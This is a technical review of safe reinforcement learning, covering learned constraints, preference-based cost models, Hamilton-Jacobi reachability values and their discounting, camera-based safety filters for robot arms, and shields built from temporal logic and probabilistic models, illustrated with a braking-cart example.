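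The sluggish car has a larger unavoidable-failure set because it reverses and turns more slowly. An agile car facing the obstacle can reverse at 0.9, faster than any disturbance can push it forwards. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong disturbance pushes it towards the obstacle while it tries to turn away. A half turn takes it about 4.5 units of time, compared with 2.1 for the agile car. The sluggish car therefore has many positions outside the obstacle from which it can't avoid a collision, and these positions vary with its heading.

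The learned constraints resembled the numerical solutions for both cars. Only the sluggish car really tests whether the learned constraint is the unavoidable-failure set rather than the obstacle, because the agile car's unavoidable-failure set is hardly larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the difference had gone unnoticed because earlier work on inverse constraint learning mostly used agile systems.

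The evidence from that test is mostly visual. Qadri and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) over three training runs in support of their claim. But according to the chart's caption, the scores compare the learned set with the true failure set, which is the obstacle itself. If the caption is correct, this is the wrong comparison, because a classifier that matched the sluggish car's unavoidable-failure set perfectly would lose precision by flagging many states outside the obstacle. The maps also depend on a cut-off. The network's output runs from −1 to 1 instead of to infinity, and the researchers count a state as unsafe above 0.6. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, which they limited to about 200 tasks because every round has to train a new policy for each task.

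The numerical solution counts a state as unsafe if the worst possible wind would force a crash from there. An expert driving in milder wind could pass through such a state and survive, which could lead the classifier to label it safe. The two sets therefore match exactly only if the expert avoids every such state.

### Moving a constraint to another machine

A constraint learned from one machine may be wrong for another, because the unavoidable-failure set depends on the machine's brakes and steering. Suppose a second cart has stronger brakes that reduce its speed by 2 per step. From a speed of 5, it rolls 3 cells, then 1, and stops after 4 cells, while the original cart needs 10.

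A constraint learned from the original cart would make the strong-braked cart too cautious. At a speed of 5, it would have to stay at least 11 cells from the barrier, although 5 cells would be enough. If it starts at d = 8, v = 5, it has already violated the constraint, so no policy can satisfy it.

In the opposite direction, the original cart inherits a constraint that forbids only d ≤ 4 at a speed of 5. Training a policy under this constraint does no harm, because the policy will learn to brake early enough to stay out of the forbidden states. Qadri and colleagues agree when the constraint comes from a machine so agile that its unavoidable-failure set equals the failure set, but they say that a constraint from a moderately agile machine will make the sluggish one too cautious.

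That second conclusion doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that every state that is lost for the more agile machine is also lost for the less agile one. A less agile machine that can stay safe can therefore also stay out of the inherited set, so the constraint rules out none of its safe behaviour. For example, the original cart can brake to a standstill from d = 11, v = 5 without entering any state that the strong-braked cart's constraint forbids.

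In this direction, it can be dangerous to use the inherited constraint as a map of safe states without training a new policy. At d = 8 and v = 5, the map shows the original cart as safe, but the cart can no longer stop in time. An emergency brake triggered only when the cart reached the forbidden region would act too late.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning constraints from several machines and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. They haven't tested this. If the machines differ only in how agile they are, the result will be the constraint of the most agile one. The method helps more when one machine brakes well and another turns well, because each can avoid failure from some states where the other can't, and those states are then removed from the estimated failure set.

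### Learning cost from human judgements

People who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge an attempt at it. In preference learning, a person compares two runs and picks the safer one. The usual statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, assigns each run a learned total cost Ĉ and assumes that the person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

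When two runs differ in cost by 1, the lower-cost run has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding the same amount to the cost of every run changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone can't determine whether a run is within the cost limit. Li and colleagues therefore also collect a safe or unsafe label for each run, and train the model to give safe runs a cost below 0 and unsafe runs a cost above 0.

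Even with these labels, the model can rank and classify every run correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose the limit is an average of 20 unsafe steps per run, nine runs have 10 each and a tenth has 150. The true average is 24, which breaks the limit. Relative to the limit, the true costs are −10 for each of the nine runs and +130 for the tenth. A model that estimated these costs as −10 and +10 would get every label right, but its average would be −8, so a policy that breaks the limit would appear to satisfy it. Li and colleagues argue that this often happens, because one collision tends to lead to others, giving a few runs very high costs, while the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce symmetric distributions.

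Their method, PbCRL, trains the model to give unsafe runs a cost above a margin δ instead of just above 0. While the policy trains, the program collects a small number of new labels and adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. The table shows results on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, averaged over five training runs. Each cell gives the return, then the true cost. The second column shows PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true costs, and RLSF is an earlier method that learns a binary cost from feedback on short segments.

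| Task (cost limit) | True costs supplied | PbCRL | Standard preference model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.50, 20.70 | 23.41, 18.50 | 24.26, 26.97 | 5.78, 8.20 |
| Push (35) | 4.77, 36.17 | 3.20, 34.86 | 4.09, 41.85 | 1.07, 20.05 |
| Button (40) | 8.96, 38.25 | 8.73, 37.51 | 9.01, 50.78 | −2.01, 4.26 |

The standard preference model exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, while PbCRL stayed just within it and kept most of the return. The new labels mattered, since without them PbCRL's cost on the Goal task was 22.70. A starting value of 1 for δ worked best and 2 made the agent too cautious, but Li and colleagues found this by checking against the true costs, which a designer who needs the method wouldn't have. They also assume that the labels contain no mistakes or contradictions, which is optimistic for human judgements.

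The margin makes unsafe runs look worse, but the labels don't show how much worse each one is or what the person was judging. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that existing methods need to separate safety from the task in advance, using either a known task reward or separate kinds of preference label. Without that separation, if a person rejects a run because it was slow, the model may learn to treat slowness as dangerous. Demonstrations have a similar weakness. If a driver avoids the motorway because the country road is prettier, and the assumed reward counts only travel time, the learner will infer that the motorway is forbidden.

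Labels on complete runs can't distinguish the failure set from the unavoidable-failure set either. Every run that enters a doomed state ends at the barrier if it continues long enough, so the labels fit equally well whether the model places the cost at the barrier or at the point where the cart could no longer stop. A label on a recording that ends at d = 3, v = 3 could distinguish them, but only if the person labelling it has clear instructions about whether to judge what has already happened or what is bound to happen next.

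## How can an agent recognise a state from which failure is unavoidable?

A recording that ends with the cart at d = 3, v = 3 shows no collision, but the cart can no longer avoid one. To recognise such a state, an agent has to work out what would happen if it drove as safely as possible from then on. Control engineers had a method for this, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, before reinforcement learning researchers took it up. It is named after the type of differential equation it solves in continuous time. When time advances in steps, as it does for the cart, the method needs only one line of arithmetic per state.

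### The smallest margin ahead

The method starts from a margin function h(s), which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. Engineers often use the signed distance to the hazard, which is the ordinary distance for a point outside the hazard and minus the distance to its edge for a point inside. For the cart, h is simply d. The safety value, the smallest margin ahead of an agent that acts as safely as possible, is then

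V(s) = max over policies of min over t of h(s_t).

A state belongs to the unavoidable-failure set if V(s) is zero or negative, because no policy can then keep the agent out of the failure set forever. At least one policy can do so if V(s) is positive.

Nobody has to try every policy, because V obeys a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{h(s), max_a V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one after the next step, whichever is lower. The agent can only influence the second, so it picks the action that makes it as large as possible.

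For the cart, the solution is the earlier formula, V = d − v(v − 1)/2, which is 0 at (3, 3) and 2 at (5, 3). From (5, 3), braking leads to (3, 2), which also has a value of 2. Coasting leads to (2, 3), with a value of −1, and accelerating leads to (1, 4), with a value of −5. (The negative values are calculated as if the cart could roll past the barrier.) The agent can therefore tell that it must brake now, although the barrier is still five cells away.

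A computer can find these values without the formula. It sets V equal to h in every state, then repeatedly applies the recursion to all of them. Each sweep through the states accounts for one more step into the future. The state (3, 3) starts with a value of 3. After the first sweep its value is 1, because the best next state, (1, 2), has a margin of 1. After the second sweep its value is 0, because braking again brings the cart to the barrier.

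Qadri and colleagues used the continuous version of this computation to check their inferred constraints. Their three-dimensional grid had 8 million cells, and a six-dimensional grid at the same resolution would need 64 trillion. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have applied grid methods to systems with at most six dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint. This limit on dimensions is the main reason for learning the safety value instead of computing it.

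### A minimum instead of a sum

A cost critic adds up future costs, whereas the safety value keeps only the worst moment. Suppose one run has margins of 10, 10, 10 and −1, and another has margins of 3, 3, 3 and 3. The first run has the larger sum, 29 against 12, but it crashes. Comparing their minimum margins, −1 and 3, ranks them correctly. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a car, which must keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment and can't make up for a collision by keeping a generous distance the rest of the time.

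The cost critic rated the doomed state (55, 11) as less dangerous than the recoverable state (5, 1). Safety values put the two in the right order, with 0 for (55, 11) and 5 for (5, 1). The state (56, 11), from which the cart can only just stop, has a value of 1. Part of the improvement comes from calculating safety values for the safest possible driver, whereas the critic's ratings were for a driver who coasts into the barrier.

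Taking the minimum also discards how long a violation lasts. A robot that brushes against an obstacle once gets the same value as one that presses against it to the same depth for an hour. Yu and colleagues show that their framework can still limit cumulative damage if the state includes the remaining damage budget, which then serves as the margin.

The size of a safety value also depends on the designer's choice of h. If the cart's margin were d² instead of d, the value of (5, 3) would be 4 instead of 2, but the same states would be lost. Only the sign has a fixed meaning, so comparing two positive values makes sense only in terms of the margin used to compute them.

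### Why learning needs a discount

An agent that learns from experience updates its estimates using the states it visits. The usual proof that these estimates converge to the correct values requires a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor. The recursion for V doesn't have this property.

A parked cart shows the problem. For a cart standing five cells from the barrier, the recursion reads

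V(5, 0) = min{5, max{V(5, 0), V(4, 1)}}.

The correct value is 5, and V(4, 1) is 4. But every number from 4 to 5 satisfies the equation. An agent that starts with a guess of 4.5, for example, will never correct it by repeating the update.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, trace the standard remedy to Fisac and colleagues, who added a discount factor in 2019:

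V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max_a V(s′)}.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends and the current margin counts as the final result. With γ = 0.9, the parked cart's wrong guess of 4.5 becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.55, then 4.595, and continues towards 5. The error shrinks by a tenth with each update.

Discounting makes doomed states look safer than they are. From (3, 3), the safest path leads to (1, 2) and then to (0, 1), at the barrier. With γ = 0.9, (0, 1) has a value of 0, (1, 2) has a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and (3, 3) has a value of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39. Since 0.39 is positive, an agent would mistake (3, 3) for a safe state. The value is too high because it includes the chance that the run will end before the crash. With γ = 0.99, it falls to about 0.04, which is closer to the true value but still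 positive.

The error grows with speed, because a fast cart passes through larger margins on its way to the barrier. At a speed of 11, the cart needs to be at least 56 cells away to stop in time, so the state (55, 11) is doomed. It still has a discounted value of 17.8 with γ = 0.9 and 2.15 with γ = 0.99. At that speed, the discounted value is positive at 38 cells or more with γ = 0.9 and at 53 cells or more with γ = 0.99.

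Raising the threshold is a crude fix. A filter that accepted only values above 18 would reject (55, 11), but it would also reject every cart parked within 18 cells of the barrier. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, object that discounting requires conservative thresholds, which limit exploration, and that an approximately safe set is not safe, since an agent can leave it and fail.

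Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the error in the solution but slows learning. In the parked cart example, halving the error takes 7 updates with γ = 0.9 and 69 with γ = 0.99.

### Discounts that keep the boundary in place

Two papers from Delft University of Technology change where the discount enters, so that it can no longer turn a lost state into a safe one. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, build on an earlier formula that discounts each margin before taking the minimum. For an agent that has to avoid a hazard, the recursion in discrete steps becomes

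V(s) = min{h(s), γ max_a V(s′)}.

A margin t steps ahead is now multiplied by γ^t. This factor is positive, so it can shrink a margin but can't change its sign. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction with a single solution.

*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) returns to a discounted sum. For avoidance, the signal would be negative inside the failure set and zero everywhere else. V would be the largest discounted sum the agent can achieve, which is zero if the agent can stay out of the failure set and negative if it can't. This is a cost critic with its sign reversed, trained for the safest possible policy instead of the current one, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can learn it.

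The table shows all the versions applied to the cart, with γ = 0.9 in the last three columns. The discounted minimum uses a margin of d − ½, because El-Hajj and colleagues count only negative margins as failure. The discounted sum counts a crash as 1, and a crash ends the run.

| State (d, v) | Can the cart stop? | Undiscounted value | Fisac and colleagues' discount | Discounted minimum | Discounted sum |
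|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | no | 0 | 0.39 | −0.41 | −0.81 |
| (5, 3) | yes | 2 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |
| (55, 11) | no | 0 | 17.76 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| (56, 11) | yes | 1 | 18.76 | 0 | 0 |

Both new versions classify all four states correctly, but they give every safe state a value of exactly zero. In the discounted minimum this happens because a parked cart keeps the same margin while γ^t shrinks towards zero. The agent therefore can't tell a state with a large margin from one with a single cell to spare. The values of lost states also get closer to zero the longer the crash takes. At (210, 21), twenty steps from an unavoidable crash, the discounted minimum is −0.06 and the discounted sum is −0.12. A neural network's error has to be smaller than these values to put the state on the right side of the boundary. Solanki and colleagues had a related problem because their numerical solution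 was zero throughout the region from which the target can't be reached. They couldn't draw the boundary from it and had to overlay the one from the classical method.

The experiments compare learned values with numerical solutions of the same equations. Solanki and colleagues used a point mass that accelerates forwards or backwards, with a disc-shaped target in the space of positions and speeds. Over a grid of 201 by 201 states, the network's largest error was about 0.10 and its average error about 0.02. But the task was to reach the disc with no time limit, and El-Hajj and colleagues note that a system of this kind can eventually reach its target from any state. The test therefore had no boundary between states that can reach the target and states that can't, so the errors don't show how accurately the network would locate one.

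In El-Hajj and colleagues' second test, which does have a boundary, a car with a constant speed and a limited turning rate has to stay out of a circular region. The learned boundary lies close to the one from a standard numerical solver in their plots, but they don't count how many states the network put on the wrong side. Training also relied on a known model of the car to simulate every available action from each sampled state. Their proof covers the exact updates but leaves open whether the updates still converge when a neural network stores the values. The 2026 operators remove a known error from the theory, but these small tests don't yet show that the operators produce a more reliable safety critic on a robot.

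### Earning reward inside the safe set

An agent that optimised only its safety value would have no reason to move. Yu and colleagues therefore used the value as a constraint in their 2022 method, which they describe as the first to bring reachability constraints into constrained reinforcement learning. The agent maximises reward, but its policy must never break the safety rule from any starting state where a violation is avoidable. If a violation is already unavoidable at the start, the agent only tries to minimise it.

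The constraint uses the smallest margin under the current policy, which can be lower than V. For example, a policy that brakes at any speed above 1 and otherwise coasts will hit the barrier from (5, 1). It therefore violates the constraint there, although the safest driver would keep a margin of 5.

Since the condition applies to each state separately, a single Lagrange multiplier isn't enough. Yu and colleagues train a second network that outputs a multiplier for every state, so the penalty can be high near a wall and zero in open space. In some starting states no policy can satisfy the constraint, and these states aren't known in advance. Their multipliers would rise forever, so Yu and colleagues set an upper limit.

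Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum, assuming that the world is deterministic. They also prove that if the starting states include every state from which the agent can stay safe, then a policy that satisfies the constraint is safe from all of them. In practice, training can easily fail to meet this condition. If every run started with a slow cart far from the barrier, the proof would not guarantee safety for a fast cart near it. On Safety Gym, they reported that the agent earned competitive rewards while keeping to its constraints.

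Rao and colleagues' 2026 method merges reward and safety into one value. Without disturbances or randomness, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, h(s)} + γ min{r + max_a′ Q(s′, a′), Q_safe(s, a)},

where Q_safe is the discounted safety value of taking action a and then following the current policy. The second minimum caps what the agent can gain from the task at its safety value. With plenty of margin, the cap has no effect and the agent pursues reward. When the margin gets small, extra reward adds nothing, and only a safer action can raise Q.

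The cap compares reward with distance, so Rao and colleagues rescale the margin to match the size of the task's rewards. If the cart could earn 50 points but its margin were still measured in cells, the cap would apply in every state with a safety value below 50, and the cart would be far too cautious. A designer no longer has to choose a penalty for each crash, but the scale of the margin still affects how early the agent gives up reward for safety.

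The two values also depend on each other, because Q determines the policy, the policy determines Q_safe, and Q_safe limits Q. A tiny change in Q can switch the agent's preferred action and make Q_safe change abruptly. Rao and colleagues deal with this by updating Q_safe much faster than Q, and they prove convergence for problems with finitely many states. With neural networks on continuous control tasks, they report almost no violations at test time, but this doesn't show how many times the agent failed while learning.

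### Safe or lost, with nothing in between

Castellano and colleagues avoid the discount altogether. Their critic ignores distance and gives each action a value of 1 if it leads to unavoidable failure and 0 if it doesn't. With i(s) = 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it, the equation is

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min_a′ b(s′, a′).

An action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. A state from which failure is unavoidable therefore counts as fully unsafe, even if the failure comes late. However, without a discount, the equation for this definition has more than one solution.

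In one of these solutions, every state counts as lost. A cart parked five cells from the barrier counts as lost because its next state does, and that state counts as lost for the same reason. Castellano and colleagues call this solution spurious and prove that every other solution marks out a set of states where the agent can stay forever without failing, and which it can't enter from outside. Any other exact solution may therefore be too cautious, but it never classifies a lost state as safe.

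The equation has overcautious solutions for the cart. Suppose the critic accepts only states with V of at least 6, as if the barrier stood five cells closer. A cart inside this set can brake and stay there, while one outside can't get back in because it can't reverse. The critic therefore satisfies the equation everywhere, even though it rejects the last five cells of usable track.

To rule out bad solutions, Castellano and colleagues give the network states that they know are safe. For the cart, one such state is enough, with the cart standing one cell from the barrier. Any cart that can stop in time can also creep forward to that cell. A critic that classifies this state as safe must therefore also classify the state of every cart that can stop in time as safe, or the agent could move from a state classified as unsafe to one classified as safe.

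During training, Castellano and colleagues' agent chooses at random among the actions that the network marks as safe. The program then uses the equation to label the recorded transitions, retrains the network until it reproduces the labels, and recalculates the labels, because retraining may change them. It repeats this until the labels stop changing. In what Castellano and colleagues call a preliminary evaluation, the method did better than the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The proof applies only to exact solutions in a deterministic environment with a finite set of actions. A network whose outputs are consistent across every recorded transition can still be wrong about states that the agent never visited.

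### Safety values from camera images

All these methods assume that the agent knows its state, but many robots have only cameras and a few internal sensors. An encoder can compress the images into a latent representation, a much shorter list of numbers, and the critic can then learn safety values for points in this latent space. For example, a 2021 method in Ganai and colleagues' survey compressed a race car's camera view and speed into 40 numbers.

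A single image can leave out motion. A photograph of the cart at (3, 3) looks the same as one at (3, 1), but failure is unavoidable from the first state, while the second has a safety value of 3. The latent representation has to include motion, or the critic will give both states the same value.

In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one such critic for several two-armed robots. Their system gets its scene description from HoloBrain-0, a network that other researchers had trained on robot data. It adds the speed and position of each part of the arms, and the distance and direction from each part to what the cameras see. During training, a simulator supplies the true margin, the smallest signed distance between an obstacle and the robot or anything it is holding. A second network learns the safest movement for each joint.

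Together these networks form a safety filter. At each step, a planner proposes an action. If the critic gives it a value of zero or more, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot makes the safest movement. The planner received no information about the obstacle, which always blocked its planned path during the tests. Tabbara and colleagues trained the filter on four robots at a time and also tested it on the fifth. The table shows the percentage of simulated episodes with a collision, averaged over five tasks.

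| Robot | No filter | Filter, robot included in training | Filter, robot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

On average, the filter prevented more than a third of the collisions on familiar robots and about a fifth on unfamiliar ones. For Piper, collisions became more frequent when the filter hadn't trained on it. Two of the robots did better when left out of training than when included, so chance differences between training runs are probably large. The robots left out may also still be partly familiar, because HoloBrain-0's own training could have included them. The filter also reduced the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task, from 32.2% to 23.7% on familiar robots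 and 29.4% on unfamiliar ones.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested the filter without the added speeds and positions. The collision rate was no higher, at 37.1% on familiar robots and 49.7% on unfamiliar ones. This doesn't mean that motion is irrelevant to safety, because these arms may stop so quickly that the unavoidable-failure set is hardly larger than the obstacle, as with the agile car in Qadri and colleagues' experiment.

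The discount may explain some of the remaining collisions. The critic uses Fisac and colleagues' formula with γ = 0.9 and a threshold of zero, the combination that approved a cart at 38 cells when it needed 56. The planner may also be a cause, because it makes a new plan after each intervention that still ignores the obstacle, and this plan may steer the arm straight back towards it. Rao and colleagues describe this back-and-forth as a general weakness of filters that switch between two controllers, and it can make the machine jitter at the edge of the safe set.

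The filter hasn't run on a physical robot. Its calculations take about 73 milliseconds per step on the graphics processor used in the experiments, while the controller's rate of 25 steps per second allows only 40. This delay is too long for a moving arm, though not for a simulator, which can pause between steps. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter offers no formal guarantee and suggest calibrating it statistically, an approach also covered in the discussion of how to test a learned risk estimate.

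### When something pushes back

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can also account for wind, slippery ground or faulty brakes. It treats the disturbance as an opponent that always does the most damage it can:

V(s) = min{h(s), max_a min_w V(s′)},

where w is the disturbance. Suppose the cart's brakes can slip once per run, so that the cart coasts for one step. The worst moment is the first, when the cart is fastest, and the slip adds v cells to the stopping distance. The value of (5, 3) then falls from 2 to −1, and the state is lost.

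The answer depends on what the opponent is allowed to do. If it can make the brakes slip at every step, failure counts as unavoidable for every moving cart, as it did under Hans and colleagues' definition. Ganai and colleagues list this excessive caution among the method's open problems, along with how to use probabilities without giving up useful guarantees.

As of 2024, their survey's overview included seven methods that learn without a model. Five of these assumed no disturbance, and none allowed for an opponent. The methods that did allow for an opponent needed a model of the system and handled systems of at most ten dimensions. Rao and colleagues have begun to close this gap with an operator that includes an opponent and learns without a model.

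The survey lists two other problems. One is verifying that a learned function solves the equation, since a network can fit its training data and still misplace the boundary. The other is keeping the agent safe while it learns, because a cart without a model can learn that failure is unavoidable from (3, 3) only after some run has reached the barrier and later updates have propagated that margin back to (3, 3).

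## What does a shield guarantee, and what must be known to build one?

An engineer with a model of the cart can calculate from its stopping distance that (3, 3) is lost, without having to observe a crash. A shield applies this knowledge from the first step of training, when the agent has learned nothing and a filter based on a learned cost or safety value has no reliable estimate to use.

### From a written rule to a list of safe actions

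Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took shields from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, and adapted them to agents that learn. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They build a shield for the valve's controller in four steps:

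1. The engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100). One of the valve rules is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means that a valve that closes must stay closed for two more steps.
2. The engineer supplies an abstract model of the environment. It has to include everything that can happen after each action, but it needs no probabilities and can leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule, such as the tank's heater.
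3. A program turns the rule and the model into a game in which the environment and the controller take turns. The environment may pick any outcome that the model allows. The program then finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the controller can obey the rule for ever, whatever the environment picks.
4. In each state, the shield allows the actions that lead into the winning region under every possible outcome.

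The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, in which 3 litres could flow out. It also forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since 6 litres could flow in over three seconds. Closing the valve at 3 litres might do no harm if nobody is using the water, but the shield blocks it because, under the model, the tank could run empty.

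The method works only for rules that are broken at a definite moment, such as "never touch the barrier". It can't enforce "reach the goal eventually", because an agent that hasn't arrived yet may still do so. A shield of this kind therefore can't make an agent complete its task. For example, a cart that stays parked forever obeys the barrier rule.

For the cart, the program can find the winning region by elimination. It starts with every state in which d is above 0 and deletes those from which every action leads to the barrier or to a deleted state. It deletes (1, 2) in the first pass and (3, 3) in the second, and stops when a pass deletes nothing. The remaining states are those with a positive safety value. The table shows why checking only the next position isn't enough when the cart is at (4, 3).

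| Action | Next state | Reaches the barrier on this step? | Can the cart still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (2, 2) | no | yes |
| Coast | (1, 3) | no | no |
| Accelerate | (0, 4) | yes | no |

The shield allows only braking. A check of the next position rejects only acceleration, so it also allows coasting, which leaves the cart one cell from the barrier at a speed of 3.

### Before or after the agent chooses

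Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent the list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

When a shield replaces an action the agent has already chosen, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from the replacement. Suppose the agent at (4, 3) chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead. The designer can punish the agent for choosing to accelerate, or assign the reward from braking to acceleration. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that gave the shield a ranking of three actions and received no punishment found the best path.

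The shielded agents in the grid tests never received the negative rewards that mark a violation, and they tended to learn faster than the unshielded ones. In a simulation of a car driving round a block, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

### A guarantee about a model

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, during or after training, as long as the environment does only what the abstract model allows. The guarantee applies to the rule as written, and it depends on the model and on the labels the shield uses to identify the environment's state. An error in the rule, the model or the labels can lead to an accident despite the proof.

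A shield's rules may leave out a danger. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The submarine never broke these rules, but they didn't cover the enemies that can also destroy it. Its score was about the same as without a shield.

The model may leave out an outcome. If braking always reduces the cart's speed by 1 in the model, the shield lets the cart reach (4, 3), where a single slip of the brakes is fatal. The construction also counts any outcome that the model excludes as a win for the controller. This is reasonable in a proof, since the guarantee covers only behavior that the model allows, but the guarantee no longer holds once the machine does something the model excludes.

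The labels may be wrong as well. If the cart is at d = 4 and moving at 3 but the speedometer shows 2, the shield allows coasting, which would be safe at a speed of 2. The cart then ends up at (1, 3). The Seaquest agent saw only the screen, but the researchers took the shield's inputs directly from the game's internal state, a source that a robot with cameras doesn't have.

### When no action is free of risk

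If the cart's brakes can slip at any step, a moving cart is never certain to stop, so this kind of shield never lets a parked cart move. A probabilistic shield instead calculates how likely each action is to end in failure and blocks those whose risk is above a threshold.

Tempest, a program for computing such shields, is the subject of Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They define the risk of taking action a in state s as

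risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P gives their probabilities. The last factor is the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule from s′ within h − 1 further steps, and h is the horizon, which can be infinite. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this one action.

For the cart whose brakes slip one time in a hundred, braking at (4, 3) carries a risk of about 0.03, and the other two actions carry a risk of 1. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows only braking. With a threshold of 0.01, no action qualifies, so Tempest falls back on the least risky one, which is still braking, even though its risk is about three times the threshold.

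A shield with a short horizon can miss later crashes, a problem that also affects learned step counts. With perfect brakes, a shield with a horizon of 15 steps would calculate a risk of 0 for an action that makes a crash 21 steps later unavoidable.

### Tempest on slippery tiles

To build a shield with Tempest, a researcher normally has to describe the environment in the PRISM modelling language, which few people who train agents know. Pranger and Könighofer removed this step for grid worlds built with their Minigrid Safe, which generates the PRISM model automatically from the definition of the grid. Minigrid Safe also adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters to a popular library of grid worlds. They also connected Tempest to the Python tools that most reinforcement learning researchers use.

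They tested the system in two worlds and averaged each result over five training runs. In the first, the agent has to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile tilts. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 made the agent keep its distance from the lava. Both shielded agents earned a high reward early in training with few falls. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

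In the second world, an adversary patrols the grid, and the shield's threshold is 0. The adversary follows a fixed route, but in the model it may do whatever is worst for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily.

Each shield had an exact model of its world, because the same definition produced both the model and the world. The comparison is therefore between an agent for which a program has already identified the dangerous actions and one that has to discover them. It shows how much a correct model helps, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

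### What a threshold permits over many steps

A shield can limit the risk of each action without limiting the risk of a whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with an agent that passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can move on safely or take an action with a 10% chance of failure. In the third, a 10% chance of failure is unavoidable.

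Suppose the threshold is 0.2. Assuming the agent won't gamble again, each gamble has a calculated risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A shield that checks one action at a time therefore allows both gambles, but an agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

The gap grows with the length of the run. Suppose a robot walks along the edge of a lava lake and has a 0.1% chance of slipping in at each step. If it could always leave the edge safely on the next step, each step along the edge would have a risk of 0.001, a tenth of a 0.01 threshold. After 1,000 such steps, the chance that it has fallen in is 63%. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the specified threshold, but by their own definition the threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. The exception is a threshold of 0 with an unlimited horizon, as in the world with the adversary,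 because a run has no risk if none of its steps do.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both keep the probability of failure over a whole run within a limit and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. An agent that takes the fatal action on only one side is within the limit, whichever side that is. To leave both such agents unchanged, a shield has to allow the fatal action on both sides, and then an agent that always takes it will always fail. The shield observes only one side in each run, so it has no information about what the agent would have done on the other.

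The designer must therefore decide what the shield should assume about paths that the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues propose a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths, and an optimistic one, which assumes the safest. The pessimistic shield keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. The optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and can't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. They also build shields that start strict and add permitted choices one at a time from recorded behaviour, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These were safe and much less restrictive, but they can need many recorded choices.

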